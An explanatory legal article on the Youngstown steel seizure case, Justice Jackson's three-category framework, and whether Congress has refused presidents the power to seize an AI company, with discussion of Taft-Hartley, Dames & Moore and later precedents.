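# Congressional refusal of seizure powers and presidential takeover of an AI company

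## The steel seizure of 1952 and the argument about AI companies

The steel seizure case is the leading American decision on what a president may do without the permission of Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Harry Truman had no power to take over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Lawyers still cite the case when a president claims an emergency power that no statute grants, and in 2025 and 2026 a few writers brought it into discussions of AI companies. The argument based on the case is roughly that a president who seized an AI company today would be in Truman's weak legal position, because Congress has refused to give presidents that power. The argument depends largely on whether Congress has in fact refused or has simply never addressed the subject.

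### How Truman took the mills

In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers could not agree on new contracts. The union, the United Steelworkers of America, gave notice on 18 December that its members would strike when the old contracts ran out at the end of the month. Truman sent the dispute to the federal Wage Stabilization Board, and the union held off while the board heard it. The board issued its recommendations on 20 March 1952. The union accepted them, the companies rejected them, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

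A few hours before that deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Truman argued that a stoppage would put American soldiers in Korea in greater danger because nearly all weapons need steel. He relied on the Constitution and laws in general and on his position as commander in chief, and named no particular statute.

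Government possession left much of the mills' management and finances in place. Sawyer told the president of each company to serve as operating manager for the United States and to follow Sawyer's directions. Unless he decided otherwise, the managers went on collecting and paying out money in the company's name, and the company could still pay dividends to its shareholders and interest to its bondholders. He was to return each plant once he judged that national defense no longer required government possession. But the owners lost final authority over the mills, and Sawyer could now set wages and working conditions, which the companies and the union had been fighting about.

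Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later. Congress took no action to approve or end it. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government's lawyers replied that the president had an "inherent power" to order the seizure. Two statutes then allowed him to take property under certain conditions, but the lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions of either. One was the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The government called the act's procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis.

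On 30 April a federal district judge issued an injunction that barred Sawyer from keeping the plants. An appeals court suspended the injunction the same day, so the government kept the mills while the U.S. Supreme Court took up the case. The Court heard argument on 12 May and upheld the injunction on 2 June, and Truman returned the mills at once. The seizure had lasted eight weeks, and Congress's silence during that time did not save it.

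### Jackson's three categories

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. According to Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress*, the pivotal point of Black's opinion is that the president could not order the seizure without prior authorization, because Congress could have ordered it. Under that rule, it does not matter whether Congress refused the power or never considered it. An opponent of an AI seizure would only have to show that no statute allows it.

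Later judges have drawn more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who joined the ruling. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* counts dozens of cases that cite it. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on it heavily in the case about Donald Trump's immunity from prosecution, according to Just Security. In Jackson's framework, it matters a great deal whether Congress has refused the president a power or has been silent about it.

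Jackson started from the idea that a president's powers are not fixed. They grow or shrink according to what Congress has done about the same subject. He sorted the possible situations into three groups, which he himself called somewhat over-simplified:

1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president then has all of his own powers plus everything that Congress can delegate to him. A court would start from a strong presumption that a seizure under such a statute was valid.
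2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president must then fall back on whatever powers the Constitution gives him directly. This is the "zone of twilight", where both branches may hold authority over the subject at once, or where nobody is sure which of them holds it. Jackson thought that inertia or indifference in Congress may sometimes enable a president to act here, and that the result would depend more on the pressure of events than on abstract theory.
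3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb".

In Jackson's third category, the president has only his own constitutional powers minus any constitutional powers that Congress has over the matter. If Congress has full power to regulate a subject, such as the taking of private property for public use, the president has power left only if part of that subject lies wholly beyond the reach of Congress. He would keep some power over command of the army, because Jackson accepted that Congress cannot take that command away from him. Jackson wrote that to uphold the steel seizure, the Court would have had to hold that Congress had no control over the seizure of strike-bound industries, which he was not willing to do.

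Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category by ruling out the other two. The government admitted that Congress had not authorized the seizure, which ruled out the first. He ruled out the second because Congress had already passed laws on when and how the government may take private property, and Truman had used none of them. Such rules can be called *statutory coverage*, meaning that Congress has enacted a way of doing something, so doing it another way conflicts with the statute. Black and others also pointed out that Congress in 1947 had rejected an amendment that would have allowed emergency seizures in labor disputes. Someone who wants to place the seizure of an AI company in the same category needs something comparable to these statutes and this recorded refusal.

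### What seizing an AI company would involve

Like a steel company, an AI company owns buildings and machinery, but it also owns model weights. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes these as the billions of numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. To operate the company, a government would need the weights, the chips to run them on, and the data centers that house the chips. These may not all have the same owner. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies its computing, so if a president seized only Anthropic, the government might have to buy computing from Amazon.

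In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a leading AI company, argues that much of what keeps such a company ahead is the knowledge of a small number of researchers, and that a government can replace the chief executive but cannot make a researcher stay or work hard. The steelworkers of 1952 supported the seizure and had good reason to stay at work. Researchers who object to a government takeover could go to a competitor, and many are rich enough not to need the job. jhallard adds that this leverage may shrink as the companies automate more of their own research. The researchers' leverage affects what a president would gain from a seizure but doesn't bear directly on whether it would be lawful, and jhallard disclaims any legal analysis.

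If a president copied the 1952 steel seizure order, a cabinet secretary would take possession of the AI company, and its chief executive would become an operating manager for the government. Most employees would notice little on the first day, but the secretary would decide which models to train, who could use them, and which safeguards to keep.

People often use "nationalization" for much less than this. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) uses the word in its headline for a story about government ownership stakes. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* puts formal seizure at the far end of a range of controls and judges that the United States is not close to it. A simple way to tell these apart is to ask who possesses the business and gives its managers orders.

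Under ordinary regulation, a company's owners still run it. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, in an order since rescinded, to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, but their owners stayed in control.

A shutdown order can badly hurt a company without taking it from its owners. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The company temporarily lost the use of its best products, but it kept its weights, staff and management, and the government did not operate any part of it.

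A *priority order* under Title I of the Defense Production Act makes a company accept and fill a government contract ahead of its other business. Its owners keep the company but lose some of their freedom to choose customers and terms. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026, most likely with Title I.

A share purchase is also different, because the owners agree to it. In August 2025 President Trump announced that the government would take 10% of the chipmaker Intel, which made it the largest shareholder. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article, notes that Congress had passed no law authorizing the deal. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that Washington held stakes in 40 companies by November 2026. Such purchases may well face legal objections, and a sale made under enough pressure looks less voluntary. But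 a willing seller has not had its property seized, so it would have difficulty relying on *Youngstown*.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a harsher measure, in which the government would take half the stock of the major AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), Trump effectively endorsed the premise. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2026) objects that the plan would violate the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. This objection would apply even if Congress enacted the plan, whereas the argument from *Youngstown* applies only to a president who acts alone.

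### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument that a president could not lawfully seize an AI company goes as follows.

1. The takeover is a seizure of the kind that the Supreme Court judged in 1952.
2. No statute in force authorizes it.
3. Congress has refused to give the president this power, and has not merely been silent about it.
4. An act that Congress has refused to authorize falls into Jackson's third category.
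5. The president has no exclusive constitutional power, beyond the control of Congress, that would save the act.

If all five premises are true, the president loses. Only the fourth is fairly safe, because it follows almost directly from Jackson's definition. Even there, the phrase "implied will" leaves room to argue about how clear a refusal has to be.

Premise 1 holds for a president who copies Truman's order, but not for the lesser controls. Truman intervened in a wage dispute, as several of the justices emphasized, and a government lawyer would argue that taking over an AI company to keep a dangerous model out of enemy hands is different. This reply to premise 1 seems weak, since Truman also said he was acting for national defense, and the owners lose control in the same way whatever the reason.

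It is a stronger objection to premise 5. Justice Harold Burton noted that the Court was not dealing with an imminent invasion or a threatened attack, and a president who called an AI model a weapon would try to argue that he faced such an emergency. Jackson's opinion would give that president little help, because Jackson thought a president has no military power, without support of law, to seize property just because the armed forces need it.

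Premise 2 is open to dispute because Title I is broad. Besides letting the government put its orders ahead of other customers', the statute allows a president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls these wider powers largely untested. The words he quotes don't mention taking possession of a company, and courts have lately been skeptical of officials who find vast powers in vague statutes. Still, a president's lawyers would have statutory text to rely on, unlike Truman's. The act could lapse, however. Rozenshtein gave September 2026 as the end of its latest extension, but the Trump administration was invoking it in October to raise fuel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports, so at least part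 of it appears to have survived that date.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful. Its supporters can cite the part of the Defense Production Act that let presidents *requisition* property (take it by executive order and pay for it), which ended in 1953 because Congress did not renew it. They can also cite the AI bills Congress has since considered, which would regulate companies without seizing them. Neither looks much like the vote of 1947. Legislators can let a temporary power *lapse* because they oppose it, because they no longer need it, or because they have other things to do. The lapse may even help the president a little, because Jackson relied on the statutes that already covered the taking of property, and there is now one fewer of them.

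If premise 3 fails, the seizure moves to the second category, where the president would still have to show some independent power of his own. Black's opinion would also remain an obstacle, because its only test is whether Congress or the Constitution gave him the power. But he could argue that the seizure was urgent and that Congress had left the matter open, arguments that Truman could not make with much success.

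### Who has made the argument

No one appears to have published all five premises together about an AI company. The closest is *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, which the journalist Spencer Ackerman published in his newsletter, Forever Wars, at Thanksgiving 2025. Ackerman discusses *Youngstown* alongside Congress's decision not to renew the requisition title, and he concedes that outright nationalization may be impossible under the current Defense Production Act. He still wants the government to take control, so he looks for ways around both obstacles: contract rates just short of confiscation, a congressional aide who slips the old title back into a renewal bill, and even new justices who would discard the precedent. He does not ask whether the 1953 lapse counts as a refusal in Jackson's sense.

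Others have made parts of the argument. The law firm Jones Walker wrote that forcing an AI company to remove the safeguards from its product would raise questions under *Youngstown*. That applies the case to a demand that an AI company change its product while its owners stay in charge. An article from the National Defense University's press, NDU Press (2025), cites the case as the outer limit of the Defense Production Act, and says that a president cannot use the act to break a strike by nationalizing steel mills. It also wrongly describes Truman as having claimed his power under that act. The error matters here because a president who did rely on the act would be asking a court to interpret a statute before it considered what Congress had refused.

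The closest thing to premise 3 in a dispute with a technology company comes from the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders to fill procedural gaps. In one of these cases, a magistrate judge in New York turned the government down because, in a phrase Rozenshtein quotes, it wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer."

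## What the justices counted as a refusal by Congress

Five years before Truman seized the steel mills, Congress considered giving presidents nearly the same power and decided against it. The justices who ruled against him in 1952 used Congress's decision in different ways. Black cited a defeated amendment, others relied on what a labor statute left out, and Jackson relied mainly on statutes that already set rules for taking property.

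### The vote of 1947

The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 gave presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes, but Congress meant it to last only for the Second World War. The power to seize more plants ended on 31 December 1946, when Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities. The power to keep running plants that the government already held ended on 30 June 1947.

The wartime seizure power also lapsed, but no justice in 1952 treated the lapse itself as a refusal. They looked at what Congress did next. A huge wave of strikes had followed the war, and telephone and coal strikes in the winter of 1946 had alarmed legislators. The new Republican majority, which took over in January 1947 and wanted to curb the unions, had to decide whether to give presidents a permanent seizure power to replace the wartime one.

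According to the opinions of the U.S. Supreme Court, an amendment to the House majority's labor bill would have let the president seize an industry that faced a cut in production if he thought this necessary to protect public health and security. The House debated the amendment and voted it down by more than three to one.

The Senate's labor committee also considered a general seizure power and decided against it. Its chairman, Robert Taft, explained on the Senate floor that if seizure were always available, whichever side expected better terms from the government would stop bargaining in good faith and wait for the government to step in. Taft did not oppose all seizures. He had thought of drafting a bill that would let the government take plants, trucks, and even the unions and their money, much as the British had done in their general strike of 1926. But he wanted Congress to pass such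 a law only once an emergency came, and only for that emergency.

The law that Congress passed, the U.S. Congress' *Labor Management Relations Act, 1947* (1947), is better known as the Taft-Hartley Act. For strikes that threaten the whole country, it set up a procedure without any seizure in it:

1. The president decides that a strike or lockout affecting all or much of an industry would imperil national health or safety. He may then appoint a board of inquiry, which reports to him on the dispute.
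2. With the report in hand, he may direct the attorney general to ask a federal court for an injunction against the strike.
3. The injunction can last 80 days. The first 60 are a cooling-off period for more bargaining, and the other 20 allow for a secret ballot of the workers on their employers' final offer.
4. If there is still no settlement, the court lifts the injunction and the workers may strike. The president must send Congress a full report, with any recommendations he wants to make.

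Supporters and opponents of the bill agreed that it would leave Congress to deal with disputes that the bill's procedures did not settle. Senator H. Alexander Smith, who sat on the committee, told the Senate that the bill had no provision for taking over property or running plants, and that it left a "loophole for congressional action". The committee's minority thought it most unwise for Congress to legislate about single disputes. Truman agreed. In his veto message, he complained that a president would have to hand the whole problem to Congress, even if Congress was not in session, and that major strikes might end up in the political arena. He fairly described the procedure, which he declined to use in 1952. The House overrode the veto on 20 June by 331 votes to 83, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 80th Congress > House > Vote 49*, and the Senate followed three days later.

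### Black, Frankfurter and Burton

Black spent only a paragraph on this history. He wrote that Congress had refused to adopt seizure as a way of settling labor disputes, cited the House amendment, and added that members had "apparently" feared its effect on collective bargaining. He also noted that the plan they adopted did not provide for seizure "under any circumstances". According to Justia, he concluded from this only that Truman's power had not come from Congress, so it would have to come from the Constitution.

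Justice William O. Douglas joined Black's opinion and also wrote his own, which did not depend on a refusal by Congress. He reasoned that a seizure is a taking of property, that the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for it, and that only Congress can raise the money. He concluded that only Congress could authorize a seizure, or ratify one after the president had made it.

Justice Felix Frankfurter gave the 1947 debate far more weight. He first narrowed the case, declining to say what a president could do if Congress had passed no legislation on the subject, or what a president could do through a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. The second exclusion could help a government lawyer today. If a president took over an AI company for thirty days under an order that would end unless Congress voted to approve it, Frankfurter's opinion would not settle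 whether the seizure was lawful.

Frankfurter then noted that Congress had authorized the seizure of production, transport, communications or storage facilities at least 16 times since 1916. (Justia counts 18 authorizations in the table he attached to his opinion.) Congress had limited every grant. Some applied only in war or when war was imminent, and some required the government to return a plant within sixty days after it was running efficiently again. Many applied only if, for instance, the owner had failed to meet the government's needs or negotiations had broken down. Congress often named the agency that would seize the property and usually specified in detail how the owner would be paid. He inferred that Congress regarded seizure as a drastic power, to be granted carefully and for short periods.

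A House vote against an amendment is not a law, because the Senate does not vote on it and the president does not sign it. Frankfurter therefore treated the 1947 debates and committee statements as part of the meaning of a law, the Taft-Hartley Act. He could cite a recent precedent about bus workers in Wisconsin, in which the Court had read the same sections of the act in light of what Taft said about them. On this reading, Congress had withheld the power "as though it had said so in so many words". Frankfurter thought that spelling out the ban in the statute would have been "almost offensive gaucherie".

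That is the boldest step in Frankfurter's opinion, and a judge who reads statutes by their text alone would not take it. It works only if Congress passed a statute that the legislative history can help interpret. If the House had defeated the seizure amendment and then the whole labor bill, Frankfurter would have had no act to interpret in light of the vote on the amendment.

Frankfurter also drew a distinction that bears on any attempt to infer a refusal. When Congress has never addressed a situation, a judge may sometimes infer from general language what Congress would have written about it. But once Congress has considered the question and withheld a power, a judge can't read that power into gaps in other laws. The government had looked to the Defense Production Act for support for the seizure. Frankfurter answered that Truman had asked Congress for many new powers because of the Korean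 War and had received most of them, but had never asked for this one.

Burton relied on the same history but stressed the procedure more than the vote. For him, the most significant feature of the Taft-Hartley Act was that it omitted any authority to seize an industry. Although an omission alone proves little, Burton had two reasons to think this one was deliberate. Taft had explained it in the Senate, and the Act's procedure ended with a report to Congress, which could then decide on further measures. Congress had thus kept the decision about seizure for itself, to make when a particular emergency arose, an approach that can be called *reservation*.

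Burton contrasted this with an emergency in which Congress "takes no action and outlines no governmental policy". He said only that the steel case was different, not that a president would win in such an emergency. Truman had faced a kind of emergency for which Congress had written instructions, and had made a decision that Congress had reserved for itself. He reported the seizure to Congress twice, but only after making it. Frankfurter thought these messages clearly did not meet the requirement to report and ask first.

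### Clark and *Little v. Barreme*

Justice Tom Clark agreed with the result but did not join Black's opinion. He believed the Constitution gives a president extensive power in a grave national emergency, and he said he didn't care whether people called that power inherent, implied, residual or something else. He still voted against Truman, basing his decision on a case about a ship.

*Little v. Barreme* (1804) arose after an American naval vessel, acting on the president's instructions, seized the *Flying Fish*, which was coming from a French port. A 1799 law intended to stop trade with France allowed such seizures, but only of ships sailing *to* a French port. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the president might well have had the power to order the seizure if Congress had passed no law on the subject. But Congress had said which ships the navy could seize, and Marshall inferred that it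 meant to exclude the others. A unanimous Court held that the president's instructions could not make the seizure lawful.

In that case, Marshall inferred the refusal from the limits of the power Congress had granted, which covered only ships sailing to France. There was no defeated amendment, and he cited no speech opposing the seizure of ships coming from France. His reasoning is sensible enough, because naming one direction would have achieved nothing if the president could seize ships sailing in either. It also means a statute can leave a president with less power than he would have had without it.

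Clark turned this into a general rule. Where Congress has laid down specific procedures for the type of crisis that a president faces, he must follow them. Where it has not, his power depends on how grave the situation is. Clark found three procedures that applied to the steel dispute:

- The Defense Production Act provided for mediation of labor disputes that affected national defense. Truman had used this one, by way of the Wage Stabilization Board.
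- The Taft-Hartley Act provided for the board of inquiry and the injunction. Truman had not used it.
- The Selective Service Act of 1948, the law on the military draft, let a president seize a plant that "refuses or fails" to fill a government order for military or atomic-energy supplies. Truman had not used this either.

The government replied that the Wage Stabilization Board had held off the strike for 99 days, longer than the 80 that Taft-Hartley could have provided, so Truman had complied with the act in substance. Clark called this argument somewhat hyperbolic and said it would not help the government even if he accepted it, because neither act authorized a seizure. The Selective Service Act did authorize one, and the government never explained why it hadn't used it. Clark thought the government could have ordered the types of steel it needed for defense and told the mills to ship them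 straight to the makers of planes, tanks and munitions. If a company then failed to deliver, the president could have taken its plant, even if the order covered only part of what the plant could make. This process could have been quick, since in September 1918 the government served a compulsory order on a stamping company in Pennsylvania and seized it the same day.

Clark mentioned that Congress had rejected the seizure amendment in 1947, but his rule did not depend on it, so he would presumably have voted the same way if no one had proposed the amendment.

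### Jackson's route to the third category

Jackson reasoned much as Clark did, although he did not cite *Little v. Barreme* and had less sympathy for emergency powers. The government's admission had ruled out his first category, so he had to decide whether Congress had been silent about seizure (the second category) or had refused it (the third). He decided this in a single paragraph, whose footnotes name the statutes he had in mind.

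He asked whether Congress had left the seizure of private property "an open field", and answered that it had covered the field with three policies. He sorted them by the purpose of the taking. If the government needs goods for itself, it has two courses:

- It can seize a plant that fails to comply with an obligatory government order. Footnote 6 cites section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948. The owner's default has to come first.
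- It can use *condemnation*, meaning that it takes the property through court proceedings and pays compensation. Footnote 7 cites section 201 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. This covered facilities as well as land, and the government could take them for temporary use.

The third policy applies when the aim is to protect the general economy. Footnote 8 cites sections 206 to 210 of the Taft-Hartley Act, which set out the procedure for national emergency strikes.

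Truman had used none of the three statutory procedures. He had not placed compulsory orders with the mills under the Selective Service Act or started condemnation proceedings, as Burton also noted, and he had not appointed a Taft-Hartley board. Jackson concluded that Truman, having chosen his own method inconsistent with all three, could not blame a failure of Congress to legislate, because Congress had legislated on the "occasions, grounds and methods" for seizing industrial property. Jackson therefore ruled out his second category and placed the seizure in the third.

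Jackson does not mention the defeated amendment in this reasoning. In footnote 8 he agreed with what Black, Frankfurter and Burton wrote about the history of the Taft-Hartley Act, but that history supports only his third policy. Without that history, he would still have had two statutes that allowed the government to take a plant on certain conditions, and a third that dealt with strikes by other means. People who cite Jackson for the idea that Congress puts a president in the third category by voting down a bill are relying on Frankfurter's reasoning.

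In June 1941, as attorney general, Jackson had defended President Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of a North American Aviation plant in California during a strike, and the government now relied on that episode as its chief precedent. Jackson replied that the company had binding contracts to supply the government, and that a 1940 statute already let the president seize plants that refused government orders. The company might have had technical objections, he wrote, but the seizure was "entirely consistent with congressional policy", and the owners had all but consented to it. He added that he would not let what he had argued as an advocate bind him as a judge.

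This reply gives a future president a limited argument. Jackson seems to have accepted that a seizure can fit a statute's policy without meeting all of its technical requirements. If a president ordered goods from a company under a statute, the company refused, and the president then took the plant without completing every step, the case would resemble North American Aviation more than the steel mills. But Jackson was distinguishing the earlier seizure, and he did not say that a court should have upheld it.

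### Vinson's answer

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined in dissent by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, thought the majority was wrong to find a refusal by Congress. He pointed out that no provision of the Taft-Hartley Act prohibited seizure, and the steel companies did not say that one did. The companies also admitted that the act's emergency procedure was not mandatory.

Vinson then argued that Congress had created another route since 1947. Title V of the Defense Production Act dealt with labor disputes that affected defense, and Truman had assigned those disputes to the Wage Stabilization Board. In 1951 some members of the House tried to take this job away from the board. Their leader warned that it resembled the labor board of the Second World War, and that presidents had seized plants whose owners or workers defied that earlier board. The House rejected his amendment by 217 to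 113, and Congress extended the act without changing the board's powers over disputes. To Vinson this showed that Taft-Hartley was not meant to be the exclusive procedure. Truman could choose either route, and he took the newer one with no objection from the companies and exhausted it before he seized the mills.

Frankfurter read the same events differently. The board could only recommend terms, and a Senate committee had reported in 1951 that the board had no powers of legal compulsion. In 1943 Congress had set up the wartime labor board in one section of the statute and granted seizure power in another. In 1950 it included nothing like the second section, and Frankfurter thought the gap "too obvious not to have been conscious". Title V also ruled out any action inconsistent with Taft-Hartley. So the 1951 vote showed at most that Congress was happy to have more ways to settle disputes voluntarily.

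Frankfurter has the stronger argument. Vinson makes a good case that Truman did not have to use the Taft-Hartley procedure, but the board's procedure included no power to seize either. Vinson also never discusses the House vote of 1947, the most awkward fact for his side.

Vinson is more persuasive about the statutes that did allow seizure, on which Jackson had relied. The draft law let a president take a plant that had failed to fill a government contract, and the Defense Production Act let him requisition equipment and condemn real estate. Vinson asked why anyone should read these as signs of hostility to seizure. He argued that if Congress let a president take plants that were not necessarily crucial to defense, it could hardly have meant to forbid seizure when the whole defense program was at stake. Jackson would have answered that the grants came with conditions, and that Vinson's reading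 let a president skip them whenever he thought the emergency large enough. Marshall had given much the same answer in 1804. Still, Jackson had to infer from permission to seize in some cases that Congress had forbidden it in all others, and Vinson could fairly say that Congress had never written such a ban.

He also relied on what Congress had let earlier presidents do. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), the Court had upheld President William Howard Taft's withdrawal of public oil lands from sale, even though a statute had opened them to buyers. Frankfurter accepted that long practice can add to a president's powers if Congress knows of it and never objects. Presidents had withdrawn public land 252 times over 80 years, but he found only three seizures of industry outside a declared war and without a statute, all between June and December of 1941, and considered them too few to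 count as a practice that Congress had accepted.

### Three tests for a refusal

Under the opinions, a challenger can use any one of three ways to show that Congress has refused a power. The steel companies could use all three.

*Rejection* means that Congress considered a proposal to grant the power and turned it down. The proposal has to be close to what the president later does, as the 1947 amendment was. Congress also has to decide on it, because a bill that never gets a vote may have failed for many reasons. And the members who defeated it must have been unwilling to give the president the power. Some seizure proposals have failed for the opposite reason. After Roosevelt took the North American Aviation plant in 1941, the Senate passed an amendment that would have authorized such seizures, and the House rejected it. Vinson cited several House members who had opposed it as unnecessary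 because they thought the president already had the power. In 1943 the Senate voted down an amendment that would have validated the government's seizure of the coal mines, after supporters of the main bill objected that it would cast doubt on whether the seizure was legal. A lawyer who knew only the results could mistake both votes for refusals. In 1947, by contrast, Taft's speech and the plan that Congress adopted make the reason fairly clear.

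Even a clear rejection needs some connection to a statute. Frankfurter used the vote to interpret the Taft-Hartley Act, and Black used it to confirm that Congress had not authorized the seizure. Neither said that one chamber can limit a president's powers just by voting no.

For *reservation*, Congress must have enacted a procedure for the kind of emergency the president faces, deliberately left the power out of it, and kept for itself the decision whether to grant the power later. The best evidence is a step that sends the matter back to Congress, like the report that Taft-Hartley requires after 80 days. Statements from the debates can help show that the omission was deliberate. A reservation covers only the kind of emergency that the procedure covers. The Taft-Hartley Act is still in force, but it deals with strikes and lockouts, so the refusal of 1947 would apply only by analogy to a president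 who took over an AI company because he feared that its model would be stolen. The same is true of the defeated amendment, because it was proposed to the same labor bill.

Statutory coverage requires statutes in force that lay down when and how the government may do the thing in question, and a president who does it in a way that conflicts with them. No one needs to have proposed or opposed anything, so this is the most promising test for an opponent of an AI seizure, who may find no vote like the one in 1947. The main difficulty is deciding how broadly to define "the thing in question". In *Little v. Barreme* the statute and the seizure concerned the same trade and differed only in the direction of the ship. Clark asked whether Congress had provided for the *type of crisis*, which is fairly narrow, so a government lawyer could reply that no one in Congress had foreseen a crisis over an AI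 model. Jackson asked whether Congress had legislated on the seizure of *private property*, which is much broader and would include an AI company's data centers as easily as a steel mill.

Whether statutes cover seizure also depends on which ones are still in force. Jackson's second policy came from a title of the Defense Production Act that Congress let lapse in 1953, so a court that followed his reasoning today would have to draw up a new list of policies.

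## How later courts tell refusal from silence

People who have challenged presidents since then have seldom had as good a record to argue from as the steel companies did. They have argued from treaties, spending laws and statutes on related subjects, and judges have had to decide how much each shows about the will of Congress.

### A scale of signals

No court has ranked the signals officially, but the decisions fit fairly well on a scale that runs from the weakest sign of refusal to the strongest:

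1. *No bill.* Nobody in Congress has proposed to grant the power or to forbid it.
2. *A bill that dies in committee.* Some members wanted to grant the power, but neither house voted on it.
3. *A lapse.* Congress once granted the power for a limited time and then let it end.
4. *A proposal voted down.* At least one house considered the power and a majority voted against it, as the House did in 1947.
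5. *An enacted law that omits the power.* Congress legislated on the subject and granted other powers but not this one.
6. *An enacted rival procedure.* Congress laid down a different way of dealing with the same problem.
7. *An express ban.* A law in force forbids the act.

In the steel seizure case, the evidence of refusal was a vote against seizure power, its omission from the statute, and several alternative procedures. The ranking is rough because letting a power lapse after a long debate may be stronger evidence of refusal than a vote on an amendment that few members had read. It also ranks only the evidence of refusal, and a president may have an independent power that survives even an express ban, as the Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015).

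### *Dames & Moore*: no bill, but a long practice

In November 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on property in which foreigners have an interest, and froze the Iranian government's assets in the United States. The Treasury then issued regulations voiding any lien or court decree against those assets unless the government authorized it (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*, 2013). American creditors still sued Iran, including Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that claimed about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear plant.

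On 19 January 1981, Carter made three agreements with Iran to free the 52 remaining hostages. Marks and Grabow note in *Legislation by Acquiescence* that he did so without the Senate's advice or consent. The agreements ended the lawsuits against Iran in American courts, canceled the creditors' liens, promised Iran its property by 19 July, and sent most of the claims to a new arbitration tribunal. President Ronald Reagan carried them out, and Dames & Moore sued to stop him.

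The firm lost in the Supreme Court in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Justice William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk during the steel case, wrote the opinion. According to Justia, both sides accepted Jackson's framework. Rehnquist did too, but he made it less rigid. He thought a president's act rarely fits neatly into one of three categories and instead lies somewhere on a spectrum from explicit authorization by Congress to explicit prohibition.

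IEEPA plainly covered the liens and the frozen property. The lawsuits were harder, because neither IEEPA nor the Hostage Act, an 1868 law about Americans held abroad, authorized a president to suspend them. Under Black's 1952 test, Reagan would have needed a constitutional power to do so. Rehnquist instead reasoned in four steps.

In a passage that the Constitutional Law Reporter quotes, he reasoned that Congress cannot legislate for every situation in which a president might have to act, so its failure to delegate a power does not imply "congressional disapproval", especially in foreign policy and national security. He then considered the "general tenor" of laws in related areas. IEEPA and the Hostage Act both gave presidents wide discretion in dealing with hostile countries, which suggested that Congress would accept similar discretion in this case. He also noted that presidents had settled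 Americans' claims against foreign governments by agreement since 1799, including at least ten times since 1952, and that Congress had passed a law in 1949 to help distribute the money. Finally, he found no sign of congressional opposition to the Iran agreements, since Congress had held hearings on them without passing even a resolution against them.

A government lawyer defending the seizure of an AI company would quote the first step of Rehnquist's reasoning, because most of the statutes on taking property are decades old and their drafters did not have AI models in mind. But Rehnquist did not rely on silence alone. He also needed the statutes that favored the president and the long practice. A president who took over an AI company would have trouble finding a similar practice, since Frankfurter had found too few earlier seizures to count as one. The people who lost their lawsuits in 1981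 also got another place to bring their claims, and Rehnquist insisted that the decision was narrow.

The spectrum lets judges give weak evidence of refusal a little weight without deciding whether it moves the whole case into the third category, but it also makes results harder to predict. In *Transcending the Youngstown Triptych*, the law professor Tribe (2016) makes a broader criticism, suggesting that Jackson's brilliance as a writer helped a two-dimensional picture dominate the debate about the three branches. He thinks it is time to reappraise that picture.

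### Bills that failed and powers that lapsed

Courts sometimes mention failed bills. In January 2017 President Trump ordered officials to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their help with immigration enforcement. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled against him in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018). The judges cited Jackson's opinion and noted that members of Congress had repeatedly proposed bills to do what Trump had ordered, and that none had passed. But they relied mainly on the Constitution, which gives Congress control over spending, and on the lack of any statute letting the president add this condition to the grants. They took the failed bills as a sign of how divisive the policy was, which is well short of treating them as a ban.

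The closest recent case about a lapse concerns a 120-day ban on many evictions, which Congress passed in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress did not renew the ban when it expired in July, and in September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, imposed its own. Congress extended the CDC's ban once, by a month, and the agency then kept extending it.

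The Supreme Court ended the eviction ban in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). The unsigned opinion describes the lapse in some detail and notes that Congress again failed to act in the weeks before a later deadline. But the justices based their decision on a 1944 disease-control statute, not on the lapse. They held that the statute did not give the agency so large a power. If it had clearly allowed eviction bans, the lapse would presumably not have mattered.

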